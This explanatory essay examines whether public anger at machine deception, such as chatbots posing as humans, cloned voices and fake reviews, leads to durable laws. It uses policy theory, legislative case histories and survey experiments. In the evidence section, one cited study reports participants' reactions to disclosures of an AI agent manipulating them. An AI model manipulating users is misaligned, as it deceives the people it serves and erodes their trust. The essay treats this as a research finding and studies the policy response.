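# Does public anger at discovered machine deception produce lasting technology restrictions?

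## The claim that deception provokes its own correction

Machine deception is the use of an automated system to make people believe something false, most often that they are dealing with a person, a crowd or a particular speaker. Examples include a chatbot that poses as a nurse, a program that posts under ten thousand invented names, and a phone call in a relative's cloned voice. People who find out that a machine has fooled them are often angry. Backlash is that anger once it becomes public, in news coverage, complaints, boycotts or demands for rules.

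Some people argue that discovered deception angers the public enough to bring lasting restrictions, so the problem limits itself. This self-correction argument matters mainly because it affects when to regulate. If outrage reliably brings rules, a society can let companies sell persuasive machines and wait for scandals to show which uses need a law. If it doesn't, someone has to write the rules early, when few voters care but the affected companies care a great deal. AI safety researchers debate a similar hope about "warning shots", AI incidents that are serious enough to alert people to a larger danger but not catastrophic themselves.

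### The chain of steps

Spelled out, the argument needs all of the following to happen:

1. Someone uses a machine to deceive people.
2. The deception comes to light.
3. The discovery makes people angry.
4. The anger raises demand for rules.
5. A legislature, regulator, court or platform adopts a rule.
6. The rule survives lawsuits and attempts at repeal.
7. Somebody enforces it.
8. The deceivers change what they do.

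The argument fails if any one of its steps fails. Victims who never learn of the deception have nothing to be angry about. Angry victims may want a refund rather than a new law. A court can strike down a strict law, or the law can go unenforced for decades while the regulator spends its budget on something else. Sometimes a company drops a practice out of embarrassment before any rule exists. That is a correction of a kind, but no rule then stops the company or its competitors from using the practice later.

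The length of the chain matters as well. Given that a deception has happened, the probability of a lasting correction is the product of seven conditional probabilities, each being the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier ones did:

P = p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇ × p₈

If each of the seven steps has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all seven is about 48%. At 80% per step, it is about 21%. So the final result can be less likely than not even when each step is likely.

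This view comes from the study of how governments carry out policies. In *Implementation* (1984, first published 1973), Pressman and Wildavsky followed a federal project to create jobs for minorities in Oakland, California, by building an aircraft hangar and terminal. O'Toole (2011) recounts in *The EDA in Oakland* that the project had money, apparent local support and little conflict, yet almost nothing had happened after several years. Pressman and Wildavsky attributed the failure to "prosaic and everyday" causes: too many participants had to give too many approvals. A rule against a profitable deception faces the same ordinary hurdles, and it also has opponents.

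However, Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined the Oakland model, found no empirical basis for its probability estimates, and concluded that it fits only one special case of how policies are carried out. Nobody has measured the seven probabilities for machine deception either, so the 48% and 21% figures only illustrate how the model works and are not predictions. The model also leaves out second attempts. A bill that fails after one scandal can pass after the next. If each step had an 80% chance and got two independent tries, its chance would rise to 96%, and the whole chain's to about 75%. This is probably the best reply available to a defender of the self-correction argument, but it assumes that the second scandal makes people as angry as the first, and by then they may be used to the practice.

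### What counts as a lasting restriction

A restriction is a law, regulation, court order or binding platform rule that forbids a use of a technology or sets conditions on it. Many restrictions are disclosure rules, which permit a practice if people are told about it. For example, a rule may require that people be told they are talking to a bot.

Backlash can end in three ways. It may produce a durable rule, meaning a restriction that is still in force, enforced and changing behaviour at least five years after its adoption. The anger may pass without a binding rule. Or society may absorb the practice, which continues and becomes normal, often with a label or notice attached. The five-year threshold is a convention, but a sensible one, because it is longer than a US presidential term and gives opponents time to sue, lobby and wait for press coverage to decline.

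An invented case shows how the tests work. A furniture chain puts a synthetic voice on its phone line. The voice hesitates, says "um", gives its name as Anna and never mentions that it is software. Callers take Anna for a shop assistant until a former employee talks to a newspaper. The coverage is angry for a week. If the chain apologises, promises to do better and carries on, and no rule follows, the backlash has faded.

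Suppose instead that the legislature passes a law within the year requiring phone bots to identify themselves at the start of a call. That meets the test of adoption, which the apology did not. Five years later a retailers' lawsuit has failed and the law is still in force. The regulator has fined nobody but has sent some warning letters to shops, which is weak enforcement. To find out whether behaviour has changed, somebody has to ring a sample of shops and listen. If most of the bots identify themselves, the rule is durable, even though Anna still answers the phone, because the law was aimed at the deception and callers now know what they are talking to. If Anna talks to callers as before, or the notice is on a web page that no caller reads, the practice has been absorbed despite the law.

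Even a good result on the phone would leave the cause uncertain. The shops may have begun to announce their bots because customers had stopped minding them. Comparing them with shops in a neighbouring country without the law would help show whether the law was responsible.

Disclosure rules can end a deception or leave it in place under a cosmetic change, and the difference is a current political issue. In *The storm clouds looming past the state moratorium*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, warns of weak regulation that would let companies "continue business as usual". Its example is a federal law that would require baseline transparency disclosures and restrict states from requiring more.

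### Anger at being fooled and anger at something else

Machine deception usually comes with some other harm. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) examines romance-baiting scams, in which a swindler builds an online relationship with a victim and then talks them out of their savings. A victim who learns that the lover was a chatbot may well be angrier about the lost money than about being deceived by a machine. The study's participants chatted with an AI system and with a member of the research team, and were then told which was which. They discovered the deception without losing any money, but public scandals rarely separate the deception from the harm.

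The distinction affects what a law can prove. If legislators act because a child died, their law is evidence of how deaths affect politics. It offers little reassurance that they would respond to a deception that caused no death or documented financial loss. Two rough tests for sorting the cases are whether people would still be angry if the machine had been clearly labeled, and whether they would be just as angry if a human had done the same thing.

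The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which became US federal law on May 19 of that year, fairly clearly punishes sexual abuse, with deception as one means of committing it. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and it requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It covers both real images and "digital forgeries", which are realistic fakes made with AI or other software. The maximum sentence for publishing either kind is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. For threats to publish, the maximum is lower if the image is a forgery. Prosecutors don't have to show that any viewer believed the fake.

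California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots (bots designed to meet a user's social needs over many conversations), is a more mixed case. The enacted text requires operators to disclose that the bot is artificial wherever a reasonable person would take it for a human, and to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The California Legislature's floor analysis of the bill leaves little doubt that suicide was the main concern. The bill author's statement focuses on a Florida teenager who took his own life after forming an attachment to a chatbot that played a fictional character, and the analysis nowhere suggests that he mistook it for a person. But the analysis also describes a Belgian man who came to believe that a chatbot called Eliza was real before he killed himself, so the harms of deception and suicide can be hard to separate.

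Amendments of September 4, 2025 weakened the bill in its last weeks. They required the general disclosure only where the bot would mislead a reasonable person, and limited the three-hourly reminders to users known to be minors. They also replaced outside audits with self-reporting, but kept the suicide protocol. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support in protest. The law would not cover Anna, because it excludes bots used solely for customer service, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025).

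Even so, some people do mind being fooled. *Are you an AI?* (2026) examined 1,157 conversations in which clients of a crisis counselling service suspected that their counsellor was an AI. In 250 of them the client explicitly said they wanted a human, and in two the client preferred an AI. One client begged the counsellor not to lie about it. These people had lost no money, but they wanted to know who was there. Still, roughly four in five of the suspicious clients stated no preference either way, and pleading with a counsellor does not show that someone would demand legislation.

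Pure deception may also make a weaker political cause than deception with a victim everyone pities. *Feeling Duped* (2007), a psychological account of being taken advantage of, describes an unpleasant emotion that carries a threat of self-blame, because the dupe's own decisions played a part. The psychologist Kathleen Vohs told Popular Science, for *The sucker's dilemma*, that people who feel duped "see an element of themselves in what occurred". According to *The Sucker Norm*, a review of research on the subject, a sucker also "gets as much scorn as pity". Someone who spent ten minutes discussing sofas with Anna may be annoyed but prefer not to tell anybody. If that reaction is common, some of the anger never reaches a regulator or becomes a demand for restrictions.

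### The optimistic view

In *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (May 2025), Darrell M. West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, confidently predicted that public anger would reverse many of technology companies' recent gains. West thought the companies had rarely been in a better position. Their executives had access to the White House, President Trump had repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI, and Congress was considering a ten-year block on state AI rules. But a survey that year found that 72% of US adults had concerns about AI, and people in both parties shared these doubts.

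The argument rests on a historical pattern in which advocates promote a new technology, problems accumulate, the public calls for intervention, and policymakers respond with oversight. West calls this "a common reform cycle", names cars, television and the internet as examples, and writes that "public backlash tends to prompt corrective measures".

West's commentary covers more than machine deception. Its grievances range from privacy and biased facial recognition to cyberattacks and invented facts, so it supports the self-correction argument only if anger at being fooled works like anger at those other things. Almost all of its evidence concerns the steps between deception and lasting restrictions. The survey measures public concern, and the historical examples show demand for rules and their adoption. West does not follow any of the three technologies through to enforcement, or count the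 times people were angry and nothing happened. The repealed executive order, which West cites as a sign of the industry's strength, is also an example of a government measure that did not last.

West had a point about demand. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *The coming AI backlash*, reports that state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and the self-correction argument works only if the bills pass and stay in force.

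### What each kind of evidence can show

Theories of policymaking can identify the conditions under which anger should turn into law, but this is useful only if those conditions can be checked against real cases. Experiments are the best tool for establishing cause and effect, because researchers control who learns of a deception, but they mostly measure attitudes within minutes of the discovery. Even then, people's intentions can change less than their attitudes. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants who saw disclosures of an AI agent's manipulation rated its ethics 0.85 standard deviations lower than a control group did, but their intention to rely on its advice was only 0.52 standard deviations lower. Repeated surveys and sales figures show how long such reactions last outside the laboratory.

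Only case histories follow scandals to the stage where courts, budgets and lobbyists affect whether restrictions last. But they are a biased sample, because people remember the scandals that produced a famous law and forget the rest. Counting outcomes across many scandals corrects for that bias but averages together cases that differ in important ways. The political scientists Culpepper and Lee (2026) argue in *Billionaire Backlash* that corporate scandals can open the way to reform. Lee said in an interview with Grossmann (2026), for *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that if researchers pooled every possible scandal, the effect might be neither very big nor very positive. Culpepper and Lee study the exceptions to learn what makes reform possible, but relying on backlash as a safeguard also requires knowing how rare those exceptions are.

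## Theories of when anger becomes law

Culpepper and Lee's *Billionaire Backlash* makes the best-developed case for the self-correction argument, although most of the scandals it covers involve no deceptive machine. The book starts from the premise that large companies usually get the regulation they want because they lobby constantly and few voters are watching. But many voters also hold what the political scientist V. O. Key called latent opinions, which more pressing concerns crowd out until some event brings them to the surface. Lee told Grossmann that a corporate scandal gives a great many people the same simple information at once and makes them angry together. Legislators who had sided with the industry without political consequences then have to defend that choice in public.

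Culpepper and Lee think anger produces law only if someone has a proposal ready and pushes it through before attention moves on. They call such people policy entrepreneurs, and their examples include legislators, officials and obsessive private citizens. "It's insufficient to just have an angry mob," Lee says in an interview with Simon (*In wake of public outrage, professor sees hope for democracy*). So anyone who bases the self-correction argument on this book must assume a steady supply of both scandals and policy entrepreneurs.

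### The Snowden leaks and European data protection

The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012. The draft required companies to get explicit consent before collecting people's data and let regulators fine them up to 2% of their global income. American technology companies lobbied hard against it, partly through former politicians and officials they had hired. Members of the European Parliament pasted the companies' wording into their amendments, according to Good Authority (2018). By May 2013 the committee in charge had received more than 3,000 amendments, and Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green member steering the bill, complained that all they did was "water down existing law".

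In early June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post published the first documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). They described PRISM, a programme the agency used to collect data from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other companies. Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, counted newspaper articles in the five biggest EU countries and found that the leaks tripled coverage of internet privacy. The companies had been lobbying over the regulation alongside the US government and now had to distance themselves from it. Viviane Reding, the EU commissioner responsible, called PRISM "a wake-up call" and presented the regulation as Europe's answer. Conservative members of the European Parliament began to demand a clause against NSA surveillance. The parliamentary committee approved the bill that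 autumn with one vote against, and the full Parliament passed it in March 2014 by 621 votes to about ten. It became law in April 2016 and took effect in May 2018. The final text kept the duty to tell customers about data breaches, which many firms had wanted to drop.

This is good evidence, because the same parliament reversed direction on the same bill within months. Even so, Janciute concludes in a thesis on the regulation that institutional factors decided the outcome, partly through how institutions reacted to the leaks. Kalyanpur and Newman (2019) argue in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox* that public attention weakens foreign companies in particular, since EU institutions lose legitimacy if they seem to serve outsiders. If so, the GDPR is a poor guide to how American legislators treat American companies. The same leaks produced no general privacy law in the United States. In the interview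 with Grossmann, Culpepper attributes this to the Obama administration's own embarrassment over the spying. He says the administration took longer to draft a bill and then consulted the industry until only a self-regulation scheme was left, which neither privacy advocates nor companies wanted.

Europeans were also angry about a foreign government reading their data, but the law they got regulated what companies may do with it. The head of DigitalEurope, a trade association, complained that Reding was confusing the two issues. DigitalEurope had an obvious interest in saying so, but the complaint had merit. Legislators used the anger to pass a bill they already had. After a scandal over cloned voices, they might likewise pass whichever AI bill was furthest along, whether or not it dealt with voices.

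### Goldman Sachs and the Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act was the main American response to the 2008 financial crisis, but in April 2010 it was stuck in the Senate. Democrats needed 60 votes to begin debate, and on April 26 they got 57, with 41 against (PBS NewsHour, *Financial Reform Fails Key Test Vote in Senate*, 2010).

The next day Senator Carl Levin questioned executives of the investment bank Goldman Sachs for 11 hours. The bank had been selling clients investments tied to risky mortgages while it expected the mortgage market to fall. Levin's staff had found internal emails in which employees called one of these products a "shitty deal". When Levin asked the bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, what he felt on hearing that, Viniar replied that it was "very unfortunate to have on email". Within days Republicans ended the filibuster that had blocked debate on the bill, and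 within three months it was law. Culpepper and Lee, quoted in Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), say that nobody in Congress changed their mind about the substance, and that only "the political cost to Republicans of opposing the bill" changed.

News reports from that week suggest that the filibuster might well have ended then even without the hearing. Before the hearing, lawmakers in both parties were already saying that they were close to agreement and might take up the bill within days (Insurance Journal, 2010), and a fraud case against Goldman was already in the headlines. On the day of the hearing, a second vote failed by the same margin, 57 to 41. But American Banker's *GOP Shifts Focus in Opposition to Reg Reform Bill* reports that the chief Republican negotiator, Richard Shelby, announced that day that he and the Democrat Chris Dodd had settled a central dispute over how the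 government would close down failing institutions. Senators certainly used the hearing, and the Congressional Record (2010) shows Tom Harkin citing it on the Senate floor the next morning as proof that Wall Street was still arrogant and unrepentant. It probably did make holding out harder.

Public anger also had limited power. The Merkley-Levin amendment, which would have set stronger limits on banks' trading for their own profit, never got a vote on the Senate floor. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2010) blamed bank lobbyists and half-hearted support from the Democratic leadership. Culpepper argues that the final act was still much tougher on such trading than it would have been without the hearing. In 2018 the first Trump administration loosened the rules for another group of smaller banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. Despite some gaps, Dodd-Frank probably passes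 the five-year test for a durable rule.

### Exxon and the issues people have already settled

In 2015 the news site Inside Climate News revealed that Exxon's scientists had built good models of global warming by the late 1970s, and that the company had then spent decades casting doubt on climate science. This story of deception was at least as damning as Goldman's emails, but according to Culpepper and Lee, it "sank without leaving a visible trace on American climate policy".

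They explain the difference using a distinction from the political scientists Carmines and Stimson. On a "hard" issue, voters have to work out how conflicting considerations affect them, and many know that they haven't. On an "easy" issue, they react instinctively, often in line with their party. Financial regulation was hard in 2010, so a vivid scandal could still persuade people. Climate change had become easy by 2015, and most Americans had picked a side. In 2023 Culpepper and Lee surveyed 36,000 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Americans' opinions on climate were not unusual, but they were more certain than others that they understood the issue well enough to have an opinion. Culpepper adds that Americans had less stored-up anger at fossil fuel companies than Europeans did.

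The distinction is easier to apply after a scandal than before one. Cryptocurrency is a very hard issue, yet when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, Americans split by party over what the scandal meant. Culpepper and Lee attribute the split to partisan news coverage and the founder's donations to Democrats. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the theory also requires most of the public to hear roughly the same story.

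Machine deception looks fairly promising by these standards. Culpepper told Grossmann that majorities of voters on the left and the right want AI regulated while their leaders hold back, and called this a classic case of latent opinion. But that agreement may not last, since climate was not a partisan issue in the early 1990s either. The book's evidence on machine deception is also mostly indirect. Its closest case is probably Volkswagen's "defeat device", which let diesel cars cheat on emissions tests. Cairncross lists it among the book's scandals in *Corporations Behaving Badly*.

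### Streams, windows and focusing events

*Billionaire Backlash* updates an older theory, as the media scholar Karpf, in *Book Review*, points out. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon asked why governments take up some ideas and ignore others for years. Kingdon described three "streams" that run more or less independently:

- The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials have come to see as needing action, usually because of a crisis, a bad statistic or a flood of complaints.
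- The policy stream consists of proposals. Specialists draft, criticise and revise them for years, often long before any politician is interested.
- The politics stream covers elections, changes of government, the national mood and pressure from organised groups.

A new law becomes likely when somebody connects a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable political conditions during a policy window, a short period in which a previously blocked law can pass. The window closes when people believe they have dealt with the problem, when an attempt fails, or when other events draw attention away.

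A scandal can therefore expose a problem and change the public mood, but it doesn't produce a bill. In Lee's account of American food safety law, Congress had already let about 200 bills on the subject die when Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) exposed conditions in the meat industry. Beef sales halved, and a law followed within months. The GDPR was also already in committee when Snowden's documents came out. But on AI, Culpepper admits in the Ash Center's *Sinking Yachts* that "we don't yet have a clear set of solutions". Disclosure rules may be the exception, because a requirement that bots identify themselves is short, cheap and awkward to oppose. Legislators in a hurry after a bot scandal will probably require disclosure before they try a ban.

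A focusing event is a sudden, widely reported event that pushes an issue onto the public and political agenda. Thomas Birkland's definition in *After Disaster* (1997) also requires that the event be rare and harmful, and that the public and policymakers learn of it at practically the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effects depended greatly on who was organised to make use of them. After each earthquake, an established community of scientists and engineers pressed for safer construction. Hurricanes had no equivalent group, and Congress talked mainly about relief for the victims. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

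Much machine deception doesn't fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well. A call in a politician's cloned voice that reaches thousands of phones in one morning qualifies, but ten thousand fake reviews posted over three years do not. Neither does a romance scam that comes to light gradually as ashamed victims come forward one by one.

### Why attention fades and lobbyists stay

Anthony Downs gave the standard account of fading attention in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), which describes an "issue-attention cycle". At first, experts worry about a problem but the public doesn't. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who are confident that society can fix the problem. Gradually they realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangement that causes the problem. They become discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to a newer issue. After that,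 the original problem gets less attention, though interest occasionally revives.

Downs thought the issue-attention cycle most likely where only a minority suffers, the cause of the suffering benefits many others, and the subject is no longer exciting. Undisclosed bots seem to meet all three conditions, since most people who talk to one lose nothing and cheap automated service suits many businesses. Downs also held that the agencies and programmes governments set up during the enthusiastic phase usually outlive it and continue to have some effect. On this view, a rule has a chance of lasting if it is adopted before public anger fades.

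The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake stay politically active after the public loses interest. As a hypothetical example, suppose that undisclosed sales bots cost ten million customers $4 each a year and earn five companies $6 million each. The customers lose $40 million and the companies gain $30 million, so a ban would leave people better off overall. But no customer will give up an afternoon to save $4, especially since they would benefit from a ban even if they hadn't helped to win it. Each company could spend several million dollars a year on lobbying and still come out ahead. This imbalance is typical of practices that harm many people slightly.

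George Stigler argued, more cynically, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation and shape it to keep out competitors or head off something worse. If Stigler is right, passing a law doesn't show that the public has won. Culpepper describes a case like this in privacy law. After California adopted a strict law, Amazon wrote a much weaker one and gave it to a legislator in Virginia, and the state passed it. According to Culpepper, the industry wanted to keep California's version from becoming the national standard.

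Culpepper's earlier book, *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), links the theories of reform to the theories of decay. Its central claim is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Issue salience is how important people say an issue is to them, not which policy they prefer. When salience is low, politicians rely on companies for expertise and expect no punishment for doing so. When it is high, they look for other advice because they fear losing their seats. This implies that companies should recover their influence as people lose interest. Culpepper accepts this, and told Kempf (2026), in *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, that governments almost inevitably over-regulate when salience is high and later roll back some of the rules. He regards that as a necessary rebalancing, but it falls well short of the problem correcting itself.

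In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik studied how much survived of American reforms that served the general public at the expense of organised groups. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks, but the lobbyists who wanted them remained, and Congress gradually granted new ones. Airline deregulation in 1978 lasted much better. Congress abolished the agency that had protected the established airlines, and new carriers emerged that depended on the open market. Patashnik concludes that a reform lasts if it changes who has power and who would lose from repeal, and that the good intentions behind it matter little.

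California's privacy law shows how a reformer tried to keep a law from being weakened after it passed. In 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had taken the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, was already campaigning for a state ballot measure on privacy, and the legislature hurried to pass its own law, which it could later amend. Companies then tried to weaken that law, so Mactaggart wrote a second measure that the legislature could strengthen but not weaken. About 56% of voters approved it in 2020. A private right of action, which lets people harmed by a practice sue instead of leaving enforcement to officials, could also protect a law by giving victims and their lawyers a financial reason to defend it.

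### Getting used to it

All of these theories depend on people continuing to mind the practice, even if they stop thinking about it. The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog doubts that they will. In *Two AI Truths and a Lie* (2024), he describes a cycle that begins when a company announces a tool that many people find creepy. Critics protest, the company offers reassurance, and people wince when they first encounter the tool. The company keeps going until nobody notices the tool any more. Legislators may add a procedural hurdle, such as an impact assessment. Then a company announces something more invasive, and the cycle starts again.

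Hartzog draws on work by Evan Selinger and Judy Rhee to explain the change in attitude. People stop thinking critically about things they see everywhere. They also take moral cues from what others do, so a routine practice comes to seem acceptable. Because the law often protects only what people reasonably expect, protection shrinks as expectations fall, even if no law is repealed.

California's companion chatbot law requires disclosure when a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. If reasonable people come to assume that any friendly stranger online is probably software, fewer bots will meet that test, and the duty to disclose could shrink without any amendment. Bots would then deceive fewer people, but real strangers would have trouble convincing others that they are human.

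Hartzog argues that people get used to technologies largely unconsciously, so their acceptance doesn't show that they have weighed the costs. But sometimes, Hartzog concedes, they are learning that a technology is harmless. People once found caller ID, Facebook's News Feed and turn-by-turn GPS directions creepy, and now like them. The essay offers examples rather than measurements, and nearly all of them concern surveillance, which may differ from deception. People can get used to a visible camera by walking past it every day, but someone fooled by a bot doesn't know there is anything to get used to. If people become hardened to machine deception, it will probably be through repeated discoveries and news stories, but the self-correction argument depends on those same discoveries and stories making people angry.

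### Old examples and divided media

Prospect's reviewer objects that Culpepper and Lee's most compelling examples are all at least ten years old. Media fragmentation, partisan loyalty and deliberate disinformation have all grown since then, so the mechanism may no longer work. Culpepper and Lee partly agree, writing that publics are "ever more siloed" in the information they receive and that billionaires can now "sow immediate doubt" about scandals that once would have restrained them. Karpf goes further, arguing that scandals need mass media to spread and that billionaires have been buying the media, including CBS, Twitter and the Washington Post. Culpepper and Lee propose that an independent regulator publish monthly truthfulness grades for news sites, a proposal Karpf finds "a little halfhearted".

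The Cambridge Analytica scandal is more recent than the objection allows, and Culpepper also credits it with helping to produce the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act. But it is a weak rebuttal for the United States, where Congress questioned Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and passed nothing, and the success came in one state, through a ballot procedure that many states lack. Lee gave Grossmann a better reply, which was that the public mostly doesn't think of companies in partisan terms, so corporate scandals can unite people whom political scandals divide. Culpepper also cites the bipartisan demand for the release of the Epstein files as proof that some stories still reach people across party lines. But he grants that a scandal at one of Elon Musk's companies might now split the public, and he says "our theory depends on that being right" about the claim that stories can still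 have this reach.

### Where the theories make different predictions

The clearest disagreement is over whether repeated scandals make reform more likely. Lee told Grossmann that each time the powerful escape reform, public discontent grows and the next scandal becomes more likely to bring reform. Downs and Hartzog give reasons to expect the opposite, because boredom or habit weakens the public response each time. Comparing responses to the same kind of deception, repeated over several years with similar harm, should show which view is right. The answer matters a great deal to the argument that a bill which fails after one scandal can pass after the next.

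If Kingdon and Birkland are right, equally angry publics can get very different results, depending on whether a draft law and an organised group were already in place. If the strength of the anger alone predicts which scandals produce laws, backlash is a more automatic safeguard than even Culpepper and Lee believe. Laws that depend on outrage should pass within a year or two of a scandal, while the story is fresh. A law that passes after five years of little public attention is probably the work of specialists and officials, so it offers little support for the self-correction argument.

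The work of Olson and Patashnik suggests that restrictions, once adopted, will gain exemptions, receive little funding and rarely lead to penalties, unless somebody profits from enforcing them. Rules with a private right of action should therefore last better than rules that depend on a regulator. If officials enforce their rules just as vigorously a decade later, with no scandal to prompt them, this prediction of decay is wrong.

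Hartzog predicts that people will get used to a practice and complain about it less. This prediction is the easiest to confuse with a law's success, because complaints also fall when a law stops the practice. Telling the two apart requires counting the bots, calls or fake reviews directly and asking people whether they still mind.

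## Experiments on anger and demand for rules

Optimists and pessimists about backlash mostly agree that a fresh scandal makes people angry and that angry people want rules. These are the third and fourth steps in the chain from a deception to a lasting restriction, and the easiest to test by experiment. Most of the experiments are about companies that misused people's data or money. Only a few involve a deceptive machine, and in even fewer do participants learn that a machine has just fooled them.

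### Reading about Cambridge Analytica

Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026) tested the central mechanism of *Billionaire Backlash* in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*. In March 2023 the polling company YouGov asked representative samples in France, Germany, Britain and the United States what they thought about regulating technology companies. Ten days later it invited them back, and the researchers randomly assigned them news articles to read. One article was about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and the other described the ordinary business of a familiar retailer, such as Office Depot in the United States. Both surveys were completed by 3,986 people, about 1,000 in each country.

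After reading, participants answered four questions about regulating technology companies and said how important the subject was to them. They also said how likely they were, over the next year, to join a protest about tech companies, sign a petition, contact a politician or look for more information.

The scandal article raised anger by 1.58 points, a very large effect. On five-point scales, it raised the issue's personal importance by 0.44 points overall, and support for regulation by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. Support for regulation also rose in France and Germany. The researchers had predicted no effect on Americans' support for regulation because the biggest technology companies are American. The increase contradicted that prediction but favoured their theory. The left and the right did not react significantly differently in any of the four countries. Intentions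 to act rose overall, and in Germany and the United States, but not clearly in France or Britain.

Among centrists and conservatives who read the scandal article, the share who strongly support regulation rose from 36% in the first survey to 50% in the second, and among progressives who read it, from 53% to 63%. This is the result most likely to impress a politician, but it compares the same readers before and after and leaves out the people who read about the retailer. Anything else that changed readers' answers over those ten days would therefore count as an effect of the article.

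The cut-off also makes small shifts look larger. Culpepper and colleagues counted people as strong supporters if their answers to the four questions averaged more than 4. Someone who answered 4 to all four questions in the first survey didn't qualify, but would qualify in the second by changing a single answer to 5.

Another claim is that scandals engage people who normally ignore politics. Among those who read the scandal article, the people who came to see the issue as more important had started with low intentions to act and little trust in government, and their intentions then rose. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, which is a fair description because people who give unusually low answers one week tend to give higher ones the next, whatever they have read in between. Saying that you might sign a petition also takes less effort than signing one.

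### How much of the effect is anger

Culpepper and colleagues attribute more than 99% of the article's effects to anger. They used a standard technique called mediation analysis, which combines two estimates. One is how much the article raised anger. The other is how much support for regulation rises with anger among people who read the same article. In the simplest version, the effect that passes through anger is the product of the two:

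1.576 × 0.144 ≈ 0.23 points of support for regulation

Each extra point of anger was therefore associated with only about a seventh of a point more support. The same calculation for the issue's importance gives 1.576 × 0.194 ≈ 0.31 points, about 70% of the 0.44-point total rather than 99%. The full model may have produced a smaller total, but the gap is a reason not to rely much on the exact percentage.

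A more serious problem is that the researchers randomly assigned the articles but couldn't randomly assign the anger. Suppose an article convinces a reader that Facebook can't be trusted with personal data. That belief might make her angry and, separately, make her want stricter rules. Her anger and her support for regulation would then rise together, and the analysis would show an effect of anger even if there were none. To separate the effect of anger from the effect of the belief, researchers would have to change how angry people feel without changing what they learn, which is hard to do with a news story.

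The researchers ruled out one alternative, that scandals only anger people who were already furious. Readers who reported little anger at big technology firms in the first survey moved by 0.316 points, against 0.125 for those who reported a lot. This is somewhat at odds with Lee's view that discontent builds up from one unpunished scandal to the next and makes reform more likely. If people who are already angry respond less, later scandals might add less. However, the angriest people may have had less room to move because they already wanted strict regulation.

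The article also said that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had escaped legal liability for the data breach. Culpepper and colleagues admit that this may have affected the results, but they kept the detail because real news stories about old scandals usually include a recent development. Readers may have been angrier about Meta escaping liability than about what it did. If so, the first reports of a deception, which appear long before any court ruling, might provoke a weaker demand for regulation than this article did. In that case, a fine or settlement might also satisfy people without any new rule.

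Participants gave their opinions straight after reading, so the experiment shows that a scandal story can create demand for rules, but not that the demand lasts or leads to a law. The scandal was five years old by then, and a single article could still make people angry about it. Many readers had probably never followed the story closely, or had followed it and calmed down. The participants had also agreed to read what they were given, whereas voters can skip a story about data protection. On the other hand, a real scandal can fill the news for weeks, so one article may understate its effect.

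### Bank scandals in six countries

In *Banklash* (2024), Culpepper, Lee and the political scientist Jae-Hee Jung reported an earlier, similar experiment on banks. They surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States in early 2020, and about 17,500 of them returned for the first experiment. Some read about a non-bank company, and others read one of five versions of a real scandal at a bank in their own country, such as Wells Fargo's predatory treatment of its customers.

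All five versions increased support for financial regulation, by between 0.10 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale. An increase of 0.10 is what you would get if one reader in ten moved up a full point and the rest didn't move. A flattering article about the bank and its chief executive had no significant effect.

The differences between the five versions matter for the self-correction argument. The version that focused on a particular victim had an effect of 0.11, practically the same as the plain account's 0.10. This is slight evidence against the idea that a deception needs a sympathetic victim to become a political cause, although even the plain version described customers whom the bank had treated badly. Adding comments from a left-wing or right-wing party made no significant difference either. The version that blamed the scandal on cosy relations between banks and government had an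 effect of 0.12.

Later that year the researchers repeated the government-relations version with different banks and scandals. The overall effect fell to 0.06 points. Support for regulation rose in Australia, France and Britain but did not change significantly in Germany, Switzerland or the United States. The American article was about Goldman Sachs, the bank whose "shitty deal" emails supposedly rescued the Dodd-Frank Act. Culpepper and colleagues attribute the American result to the heated election campaign of September 2020 and the German one to peculiarities of the article. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results. If an election campaign can cancel out a scandal's effect, a deception revealed in October of an election year may produce less demand for rules than the same deception revealed a year later.

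Switzerland was the only country where the government-relations version had no significant effect either time. The Swiss trusted big banks more than people in the other five countries did. Their most common answer on a nine-point trust scale was the midpoint, while elsewhere it was the lowest score. The researchers suggest that Switzerland had less hidden resentment for a scandal to release. In the technology experiment, however, the opinions of people with less prior anger shifted more. The theory of latent opinion needs to explain better who responds before anyone can use it to predict the reaction to a scandal.

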